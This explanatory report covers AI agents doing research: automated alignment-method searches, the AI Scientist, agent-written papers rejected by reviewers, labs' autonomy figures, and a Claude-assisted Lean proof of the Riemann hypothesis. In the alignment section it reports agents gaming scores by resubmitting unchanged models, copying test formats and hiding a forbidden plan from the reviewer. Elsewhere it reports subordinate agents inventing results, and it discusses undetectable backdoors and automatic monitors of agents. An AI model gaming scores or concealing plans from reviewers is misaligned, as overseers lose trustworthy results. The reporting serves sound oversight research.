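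| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly |
| Reward hacking | Satisfying a measure of the goal instead of the user's real aim |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

For each failure, one set of agents surveyed the literature. Five others then spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to retrain a small model so that it failed less often. An agent would propose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. After another copy of Claude checked the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the model, and all five agents could read the result and build on it.

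The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's rate of good answers from 60% to 80% achieved half the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on even one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

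The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and did better than no training in almost all the simulated conversations Chen and colleagues used as a final check.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

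The contest was very uneven because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check for damage scored above zero. A researcher who had seen such a result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they add that their volunteers may not represent the strongest researchers in the field. The experiment does show that agents can search through methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour that the humans received.

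In 30 further runs, the agents started from a human idea and did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. In both cases the agents had first read a survey of research that humans had mostly written, so this does not mean that human ideas are unnecessary.

In an experiment closer to what AI companies might want, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, create training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the score is weak evidence about behaviour the audit does not cover.

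### What people still have to understand

By Ortmann's standard, nobody needs to know why a training method works if trustworthy people have tested it well, but somebody has to understand the failure well enough to design the tests. When the agents optimised for only one test, their improvements did not carry over to others. The jailbreak tests disguised harmful requests by adding a string of characters, framing them as role-play, or rewording them. A method had to cope with all three disguises to score well, and setting that requirement took people who knew how jailbreaks work.

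They also have to know what the tests leave out. Suppose an agent reduces sycophancy by training a model to disagree more often, and every user in the tests is mistaken. The model will score well, but it may contradict users who are right. Someone who had read the method could predict this and add test cases where the user is right, which the score alone would give them no reason to do.

The short papers make such reading possible, but the agents produced 1,601 methods. A person could read the ten winners, though these may be among the harder methods to follow, because the methods grew more complicated as each search went on.

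People also need to know how the agents got their scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a test in its training data or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the figure counts only detected cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases, so it might have failed to recognize the same tricks in both roles. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that an agent that tried harder could tamper with the scoring.

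These tests would probably not reveal the back door that Bengio fears, since a model with one could behave perfectly until it met the right trigger. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that people can already measure. They cite Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets their errors through. There may be no test for new kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the record of earlier generations of AI to forecast which failures the next will have, but it could learn only from failures that people had already recognised.

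## The AI Scientist and its successors: research without a human at each step

The agents that worked on alignment failures started with a problem people had chosen and a score to improve. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, set out to build a system that needs neither. Its AI Scientist takes a broad topic in machine learning, thinks of a question, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it, and no person has to make a decision along the way.

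Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist in a 2024 preprint. That version started from a program a person had written, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare, and tried out changes to it. In an early outside check, experts found noticeable plagiarism in 36% of the papers they read by language models and AI scientists, according to *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people and AI agents work together in science. A later version of the AI Scientist writes its own starting program. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes both versions.

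### From an idea to a paper

A person gives the later version a theme. A language model then proposes hypotheses as short abstracts, searches the literature for each one, and drops any that are too similar to published work.

One run dealt with "shortcuts". If most of the sevens in the training pictures are green, an image classifier may learn to recognise green instead of the shape of a seven. The system proposed to discourage this by slowing down the parts of the network that learn fastest. It made a set of coloured digits to test the idea, fixed a crash, balanced the combinations of colour and digit, and later added photographs of faces and birds.

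The system runs its experiments as a branching tree, writing and testing several variants at once. If a program crashes, or a model that inspects the graphs finds one misleading, the system marks that variant as faulty and may try to repair it. It keeps developing the variants that work. The experiments go through four stages: a basic test, tuning, the main experiments, and tests of which components matter. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising variant to build on in the next. A variant can look best by luck, so the system also repeats experiments from different random starting points and reports the average. These choices among variants determine which evidence reaches the paper, as the weekend agent's choice of cell cultures did, and nobody has to approve them.

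The system writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section. It searches for related work in up to 20 rounds and writes a reason for each citation. The whole process takes from several hours to a little over 15 hours.

An "Automated Reviewer" then writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it. Lu and colleagues tested it on papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, after its training data ended, and compared its decisions with the conference's. Their human benchmark was an experiment at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers.

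| | Second human committee | Automated Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected papers that the first decision had accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers that the first decision had rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. Lu and colleagues conclude that the program performs about as well as people, though they note that the two conferences received different papers. But people reject more of the good papers, while the program accepts more of the bad ones. Suppose that 10 out of 100 papers deserve acceptance. At these rates, the human committee would accept about 5 of the good papers and 15 of the bad ones, while the Automated Reviewer would accept 8 good papers and 47 bad ones. Rejecting a good paper is unfair to whoever wrote it. Accepting bad papers becomes a bigger problem when a system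 can produce a paper overnight, because somebody has to read everything the reviewer accepts.

Lu and colleagues also used the Automated Reviewer to compare versions of the system built on different language models, and papers from newer models scored higher. The trend may well be real, since the reviewer was equally lenient with every version. The scores are weaker evidence that any particular paper is good.

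### One acceptance in three

With the organisers' agreement, Lu and colleagues submitted three AI-generated papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on disappointing results in deep learning. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were the work of an AI but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, above the average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two fell short. Lu and colleagues withdrew all three, as they had decided beforehand, because the field had no agreed standards for publishing such work.

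The paper that passed found that a certain technique did not improve how neural networks learn, according to *Nature*'s editorial, which is reprinted in The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions!* (2026). The editors considered how the work was done more noteworthy than the finding.

This was a first, but a modest one. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so one would expect about two of three typical papers to get in. The main conference accepted 32%, and Lu and colleagues judged that none of their papers would have met its standard. They list naive ideas, faulty implementations of the main idea and inaccurate citations among the system's common failings.

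People also chose the three papers. At each stage, team members picked the most promising outputs, checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code did what the paper claimed, and that the formatting was correct. They did not alter the papers. Lu and colleagues argue that without this selection the system would have written the same three papers, along with others, at greater cost. That is true, but somebody would then have had to find the three among the others. By selecting for working code and suitable ideas, the team supplied some of the judgement that the system was meant to replace. The success rate of one in three applies only to papers that had already passed this check.

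A favourable review is also weak evidence. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, about half of the papers accepted by one were rejected by the other. Reviewers have a few hours for a paper, often on a topic they don't know well. Someone who has spent months on the same question could judge the paper much better.

### Marked by the people who asked the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. The answers were not on the web, so the agent could not look them up. They then asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the agent's work.

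One question was about the "personas" that a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. It should give a warning when new data no longer resemble the data the model learned from, for example when a hospital trains a model on adults and then uses it on children.

Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credit for experiments. It could delegate work to copies of itself and ask several AI reviewers for comments. The researchers repaired a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft. The agents did the rest of the engineering themselves, including debugging rented computers that kept crashing. They also surveyed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments.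 Kirgis et al. had asked eleven colleagues for predictions, and nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

Both papers were clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the detector paper 1.

The most serious complaint was about the agents' reasoning. The detector agent thought of six approaches and dismissed them all within fourteen hours, based on small experiments with data it had artificially altered. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could draw on the model's inner workings. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original study, called this "a huge leap". A few failed attempts do not show that something is impossible. The personas agent had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing methods, but stopped after five, when the first method gave some positive results. David Africa,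 its reviewer, found the choice of experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had picked the personality traits by hand.

Both reviewers also had trouble finding out what the agents had done, even after the rewrite. Africa said heavy hedging obscured the findings, and Nguyen could not quickly separate the important points from the noise. Few people knew more about these two questions, so if they struggled to follow the papers, other readers would have had little chance of understanding them.

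The agents received good advice during their work. An AI reviewer told the detector agent that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not prove that no advantage existed. Nguyen made the same objection. Another comment, on the personas paper, described the traits as hand-picked. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications. Neither designed a better experiment, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

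The AI systems could spot a faulty paper more easily than they could repair one. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use a reliable AI reviewer to train AI systems to do better research. But apart from one lenient outside tool, none of their AI reviewers recommended acceptance at any stage. Both papers were bad, so the results don't show whether the reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

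The result calls for caution, partly because two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had made no progress. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, the agents' own reviewers raised many of the same objections, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

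The choice of model does not seem to explain the failure either. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software. This agent found a data set that had changed naturally over time or between settings, which was clearly better than using artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, its main experiments were too small, and it contributed nothing new.

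### How the laboratories measure autonomy

AI companies describe much greater progress, mostly based on their own records. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named two goals: an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. The company uses "research intern" to mean a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced scientist a few days.

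By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. This figure measures effort, so eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end count as a full workday.

How often people have to help is a better guide to autonomy. Over the previous six months, human researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition of an intern. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI calls its methods preliminary. OpenAI also reports that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. That share is hard to interpret because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while its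 code runs to thousands of lines.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

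These figures also come from the company, which based them on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the rise since February could be partly an artefact, but an increase from below 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

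Scientists can also keep control of their research while AI leads a large share of the tasks. A scientist could divide a project into a hundred tasks, let Claude lead ninety, and keep the ten that determine what the project is about. The laboratories' figures are therefore consistent with the rejection of the two papers. Agents do well on tasks that people have defined, but Kirgis and colleagues gave them a question that nobody had broken down into tasks.

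Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. No staff could follow that many agents step by step. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and a second system refers about 50 cases a week to people. These checks are for dangerous behaviour, and researchers also read the results of the work they assign.

Agents could make this easier by asking for help when they need it. Emami and colleagues gave an agent a tool for asking a person questions and encouraged its use. Over ten complete research tasks, it asked one question. When critical resources were missing, it tended to make an assumption and carry on. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, a small and now dated model, so newer ones may do better. When ordered to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and its score fell from 0.39 to 0.24. But the only answer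 it received was an automatic prompt to continue, so the drop doesn't show that human help does harm.

### Can agents do science alone?

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that larger models and better tools will not be enough for autonomous discovery. The paper limits this claim to the natural sciences, and its main example is the search for a solid material to replace the liquid that carries lithium ions inside a battery.

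They call a system a "co-scientist" if people still specify the problem, operate the instruments, carry out the physical experiments, or interpret the results. By this standard, the agent that ran the weekend study was a co-scientist, because the biologist had told it what to find out. Jedlička calls research highly autonomous even if people set the objective and supervise. The two papers largely agree about what people still do, though they use different terms for it. They disagree about whether agents can take over that remaining work.

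Better models could probably answer some of the objections. Stopping too early, ignoring instructions and writing unreadable prose are faults that developers can measure and train away. In trial runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 produced worse papers than the ones that Africa and Nguyen rejected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI receives the data and code behind a published study and has to reproduce its results. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. R&D World reports Anthropic's figures for a test of scientific research by agents, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 24.7% and its successor, released in September 2026, scored 52.6%. Neither test measures whether an agent can decide what is worth investigating, but the gains are a good reason not to assume that the failures of one summer's models are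 permanent.

Other objections concern how developers train the models and on what data. Bisht and colleagues point out that journals publish successes but omit most failures. A model trained on journals therefore gets no data on materials that several groups tried and abandoned without publishing. More such articles would not help, but different data might. In a 2016 study that Bisht and colleagues cite, a model trained on unpublished failed experiments chose conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did. Laboratories could share such records, and agents that log everything they do produce them automatically.

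Some laboratory knowledge is harder to record, such as an experienced chemist's sense that a curve has the wrong shape. An AI might learn this as she did, from years of measurements, but someone would have to give it those measurements and tell it which ones later proved wrong.

Training can also make models too conventional. Developers train them to give answers that human raters prefer, and Bisht and colleagues argue that this favours hypotheses the raters find familiar. In their experiment, 12 leading models from four providers gave similar answers when asked for hypotheses in two natural sciences. Adding agents that criticise and re-rank the ideas doesn't solve this, because they can choose only among ideas the underlying model has produced. But this is an objection to how the models are trained, and developers could train a research model towards something other than raters' preferences.

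Bisht and colleagues doubt above all that a model trained on existing science will recognise a result that contradicts that science. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a pattern with fivefold symmetry in a crystal, which the accepted theory ruled out. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. Many crystallographers also rejected it and were hostile to Shechtman for years, so people find such results hard to recognise too. But the observation survived because one person, Shechtman, kept checking it. If thousands of laboratories used copies of one model, they might all discard the same observation.

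The rejected papers fit this worry. The agents quickly gave up a hypothesis when an experiment went against it, which sounds like good practice, but they rarely asked whether the experiment was good enough to test the hypothesis. Shechtman's critics made a similar mistake when they trusted the theory more than the measurement. Both cases require judging which part of a chain of reasoning is weakest, and no one has proved that language models can't learn to do this. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become fixed on an early idea.

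### What better models would not change

Even a perfect model would have to wait for the results of physical experiments. Bisht and colleagues give the example of a calculation that takes hours and only estimates whether a material is stable, while making the material can take months. A better model could choose its experiments more wisely and need fewer of them, but it still could not learn an experiment's outcome until the experiment was run. The AI Scientist avoids this delay because its experiments run on a computer, so its success is a poor guide to how soon an agent could do the same in a battery laboratory.

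Intelligence alone would also not settle which problems deserve attention. A battery material can conduct ions well and still be impossible to manufacture cheaply or to recycle. Bisht and colleagues warn of the "McNamara fallacy", measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. An agent told to maximise conductivity will do so, while a more capable one might point out that cost matters more, and it might be right. But how much a society should pay for a battery that is easier to recycle depends on what its members value, and they have a claim to decide that even if a machine can predict their answer.

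Supporters of autonomy can still leave these decisions to people. They can point out that a professor also hands a question to a student and sees the draft months later, so science has never had a senior person at each step. An agent costs less than a student and can work through the night. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the system's creators, hopes for communities of AI scientists that build on each other's discoveries. The comparison with a student leaves out that the student is becoming a scientist, and that the professor can ask her about any step and expect her to remember it.

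Supporters can also cite the conduct of the agents whose papers failed. Kirgis et al. read the logs and found no significant cheating, though seven of eleven colleagues had predicted that the agents would select flattering results. The personas agent tested a rival method with the same training budget as its own, found that its main claim no longer held, and reported this. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the agent in charge caught it every time. An honest record of a failed experiment is useful to other scientists, even if a conference would reject it.

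For now, autonomous agents may be more useful for rerunning published analyses than for competing for places at conferences. Scientists seldom rerun each other's analyses because it takes weeks and brings little credit. Agents can now do much of that work, and the original paper provides both the question and a result to compare with. A person then has to read only the cases where the results differ, and can compare the two analyses side by side.

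The argument for autonomy is strongest where checking is fast and complete. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their criticism because a program can verify a formal proof, or report the step where it fails, within seconds. An agent can then make thousands of mistakes overnight without a person having to find any of them.

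## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof that no human yet fully understands

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis had been the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof was in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and at about 17 million lines it was far too long for anyone to read. The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed that it was correct. Mathematicians now have excellent reason to believe the hypothesis but are still working out why it is true.

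### What the hypothesis claims

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are divisible only by 1 and themselves. They thin out among larger numbers without any obvious pattern, but a standard formula estimates quite accurately how many there are up to any given point. For the first trillion whole numbers, the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by just 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error stays small however far one counts.

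Lowell Schoenfeld worked out in 1976 how small it must be. If $P(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $L(x)$ is the estimate, the hypothesis implies that for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards

$$|P(x) - L(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

The error in the estimate for a trillion therefore cannot exceed about 1.1 million. For a 100-digit number, nearly the first half of the estimate's digits must be right.

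Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. For numbers $s$ greater than 1, this is the sum $\zeta(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the "trivial" zeros, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis, as formulated in *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2 and so lie on a single line.

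These zeros determine the error in the count of primes. Each zero adds a wave to the error, and the wave from a zero with real part $\beta$ grows roughly as fast as $x^\beta$. If every zero is on the line, the waves grow only like $\sqrt{x}$. The wave from a single zero with real part 0.9 would eventually dwarf all the others, since at $x = 10^{20}$, $x^{0.9}$ is a hundred million times $\sqrt{x}$.

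One database lists more than 103 billion of these zeros, all on the line, but no number of examples can settle the question. The standard formula has slightly overestimated the number of primes in every count so far, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it underestimates them for some larger numbers.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge had already used Claude on this problem. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) credits him and a colleague, Furman, with an August 2026 result that raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from just over 5/12 to just over 2/3.

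For the full proof, he built on a method Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. The method uses the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots, where a root that occurs $m$ times counts as $m$ roots. To show that few points meet a certain condition, a mathematician constructs a nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ that has each of these points as a root at least $m$ times, so there can be at most $d/m$ of them. If the degree is 1,000 and each point is a root at least 10 times, there are at most 100 points.

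Mathematicians find repeated roots by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number in the same way. Alpöge looked for a substitute in "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. He steered the work towards chains of these lifts, and Claude proposed chains of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the primes up to $X$. For the primes up to a million, that is about a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

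Claude compiled a timeline that runs from 6 October to 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, identifies the first entry as a result that OpenAI announced that day. He also quotes Alpöge's four-page note, where Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In a footnote, Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He based his account of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

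Claude's role therefore changed during the project. Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, and at first he could judge Claude's suggestions. Towards the end Claude worked more like the agent that ran the weekend study of slow-growing cells, and he had to catch up afterwards. But he was an expert who had thought about this problem since he was a student. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that the published documents do not show that a member of the public could get such a proof by asking the ordinary version of Claude.

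Alpöge did not write an ordinary paper. His note mentions a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated that figure. Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) reports that three days later he said this had been a joke and apologised. The 17 million lines of Lean are real, though he concedes that many are unnecessary.

### What Lean checks

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, introduces it with a small example about odd numbers in a talk from 2025. An example much like de Moura's (2025) takes two lines:

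```lean
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem seven_is_odd : IsOdd 7 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines an odd number as one more than twice some whole number $k$. The second states that 7 is odd and proves it by setting $k$ to 3. `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", then confirms that the two sides of the equation are equal. If $k$ were set to 2, Lean would reject the proof, because twice 2 plus 1 is 5.

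Now suppose she mistypes the definition as `n = k + 1`. Every whole number from 1 upwards then counts as "odd", and Lean will accept a proof that 8 is odd, with 7 as the value of $k$. The error is in the definition, not the proof, and somebody who knows what "odd" means has to notice it.

Lean can also confirm a claim without showing anyone why it holds. To prove that two odd numbers always have an even sum, a user can leave the arithmetic to `omega`, a command that finds such proofs automatically. Lean then verifies the claim for every pair of odd numbers, but a reader who sees only the command doesn't learn why it is true. The reason is that each odd number can be split into pairs with one left over, and the two leftovers make another pair. Anyone who understands this can also tell that three odd numbers have an odd sum, without using Lean again.

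The formal version of the Riemann hypothesis is only slightly longer. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where David Loeffler and Michael Stoll built up the theory of the zeta function. Apart from the line breaks, it reads:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number $s$, and $s$ is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. The exception for 1 doesn't weaken the hypothesis, because the zeta function has no value there. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one at 1, and the exception keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

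A reader must also be sure that `riemannZeta`, which depends on a long chain of other definitions, is the zeta function. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) used the theory they built to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on contains infinitely many primes. This is good evidence that their definitions are right, since a mistake would probably have made the known theorem impossible to prove.

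Mistakes of this kind do happen. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced on a Lean forum that he had formalised a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis and that Lean had verified it with no steps skipped. Five minutes later, another user, Michael Rothgang, pointed to a line with a comment describing it as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function. Lean can verify every step of an argument about a placeholder even though the argument is not about the zeta function.

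### What the checkers established

The people who checked Alpöge's proof therefore had to do more than run it. On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a non-profit that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative jointly stated that they had confirmed four things: the formal statement expressed the problem correctly, the code compiled, the theorem it proved was the expected one, and the proof was valid. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians wrote Mathlib's version before this proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit their argument.

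Lean uses a small program called the kernel to decide whether each step of a proof is valid. A bug in the kernel could make Lean accept a false proof, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages for this reason, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology kept a public log of such checks. By 22 November, all 175,187 modules of the proof had compiled and several checkers had accepted it, though some complete re-runs had not finished.

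Anthropic's shares began trading the day before Alpöge's announcement, and he called the timing "horrible". Anyone with enough computing power can download the files and repeat the check, so the timing is less worrying than it would be if people had to take the company's word for the result, as they do for its figures on how much of its research Claude leads.

Koskinen's objection to opaque AI does not apply to the evidence that this theorem is true. Nobody can fully follow how Claude arrived at the proof, but the evidence comes from Lean, whose kernel is small enough for people to read and whose developers can answer for it. Mathematicians still depend on those developers, and on the people who compared the formal statement with the original problem, but this is the kind of dependence Hardwig described.

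### Results without a complete check

Mathematicians are less sure about some other recent results. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations can break down after a finite time. In OpenAI's version, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge posted papers on related equations the same day. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegation "false and inflammatory".

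Two months later, mathematicians thought OpenAI's proof looked correct but had not finished examining it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. The online publication Understanding AI reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof.

Mathematicians call OpenAI's mass release of manuscripts in October "The Drop". Understanding AI counted 706 results, while OpenAI, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), counted 722 manuscripts, perhaps because some results take up more than one manuscript. For instance, two OpenAI preprints address the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker claim that rules out zeros close to the line where the real part is 1. One excludes every zero with a real part above 7/8.

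Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and some later needed revision or withdrawal. Refereeing all 722 manuscripts at 40 hours each would take more than 14 years of full-time work. This is the "verification debt" that PAUSE describes, and a formal proof removes most of it. With a formal proof, a referee only needs to check the definitions and the final statement, and can spend the remaining time judging whether the result is interesting.

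Some mathematicians have already reworked these results themselves. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) gives a different proof, based on its author's idea. An OpenAI model wrote the first version, and the author then improved it. Someone who has done this can probably explain the proof much better than someone who has only read that Lean accepted it.

### The four-colour theorem

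Mathematicians have argued before about a proof that nobody could check by hand. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by first showing that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours confirming that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs a fifth colour, so no such map exists.

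Some mathematicians refused to accept this as a proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that it made mathematics partly an experimental science, because people believed the theorem on the evidence of a machine's behaviour. Later work removed much of the worry about errors. Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced the list to 633 arrangements in the 1990s, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean.

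Lean's check of the Riemann proof is much stronger evidence than Appel and Haken's original program, which tested cases but did not check the argument that connected them. But mathematicians were better off in 1976 in another respect, because Appel and Haken understood their strategy, could explain it in a lecture, and left only the cases to the computer. Alpöge relied on Claude for some of the strategy as well.

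However, the Riemann proof may turn out to be easier to understand. The computer's part of the four-colour proof is long because it consists of hundreds of separate cases, and decades of work did not produce a version short enough to check by hand. Nobody has shown that the Riemann proof has to be so long, and it began to get shorter within days.

### From 17 million lines to six pages

Formalisation projects led by people usually begin with an explanation of the proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians draw up a "blueprint", a map of all the statements in a proof and their dependencies, which volunteers then formalise one piece at a time. For the Riemann proof, mathematicians had the formal version first and have had to draw up the blueprint afterwards.

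On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, again working with Claude, published two shorter versions. One has about 76,000 lines, and the other, written to be more readable, has about 300,000. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the new formalisation has passed independent checks and keeps the five main theorems of the original, including the generalised hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions. At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, reading the original 17.4 million lines would take about 23 years, and reading the 76,000-line version would take just over five weeks.

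Sernau's team could cut the proof so freely because Lean would reject any version with a gap. But reading all 76,000 lines would not be enough to understand the proof, just as reading the one-word proof `omega` does not explain why two odd numbers have an even sum.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the main argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the primes with elliptic curves, which are given by cubic equations, and with theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These properties conflict. In a simpler case, a positive whole number divisible by $2^{100}$ must be at least $2^{100}$, so no smaller one exists. Divisibility seems to play the same role here as repeated roots in Stepanov's proof. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a longer account, which had reached 265 pages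 by 22 November but still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

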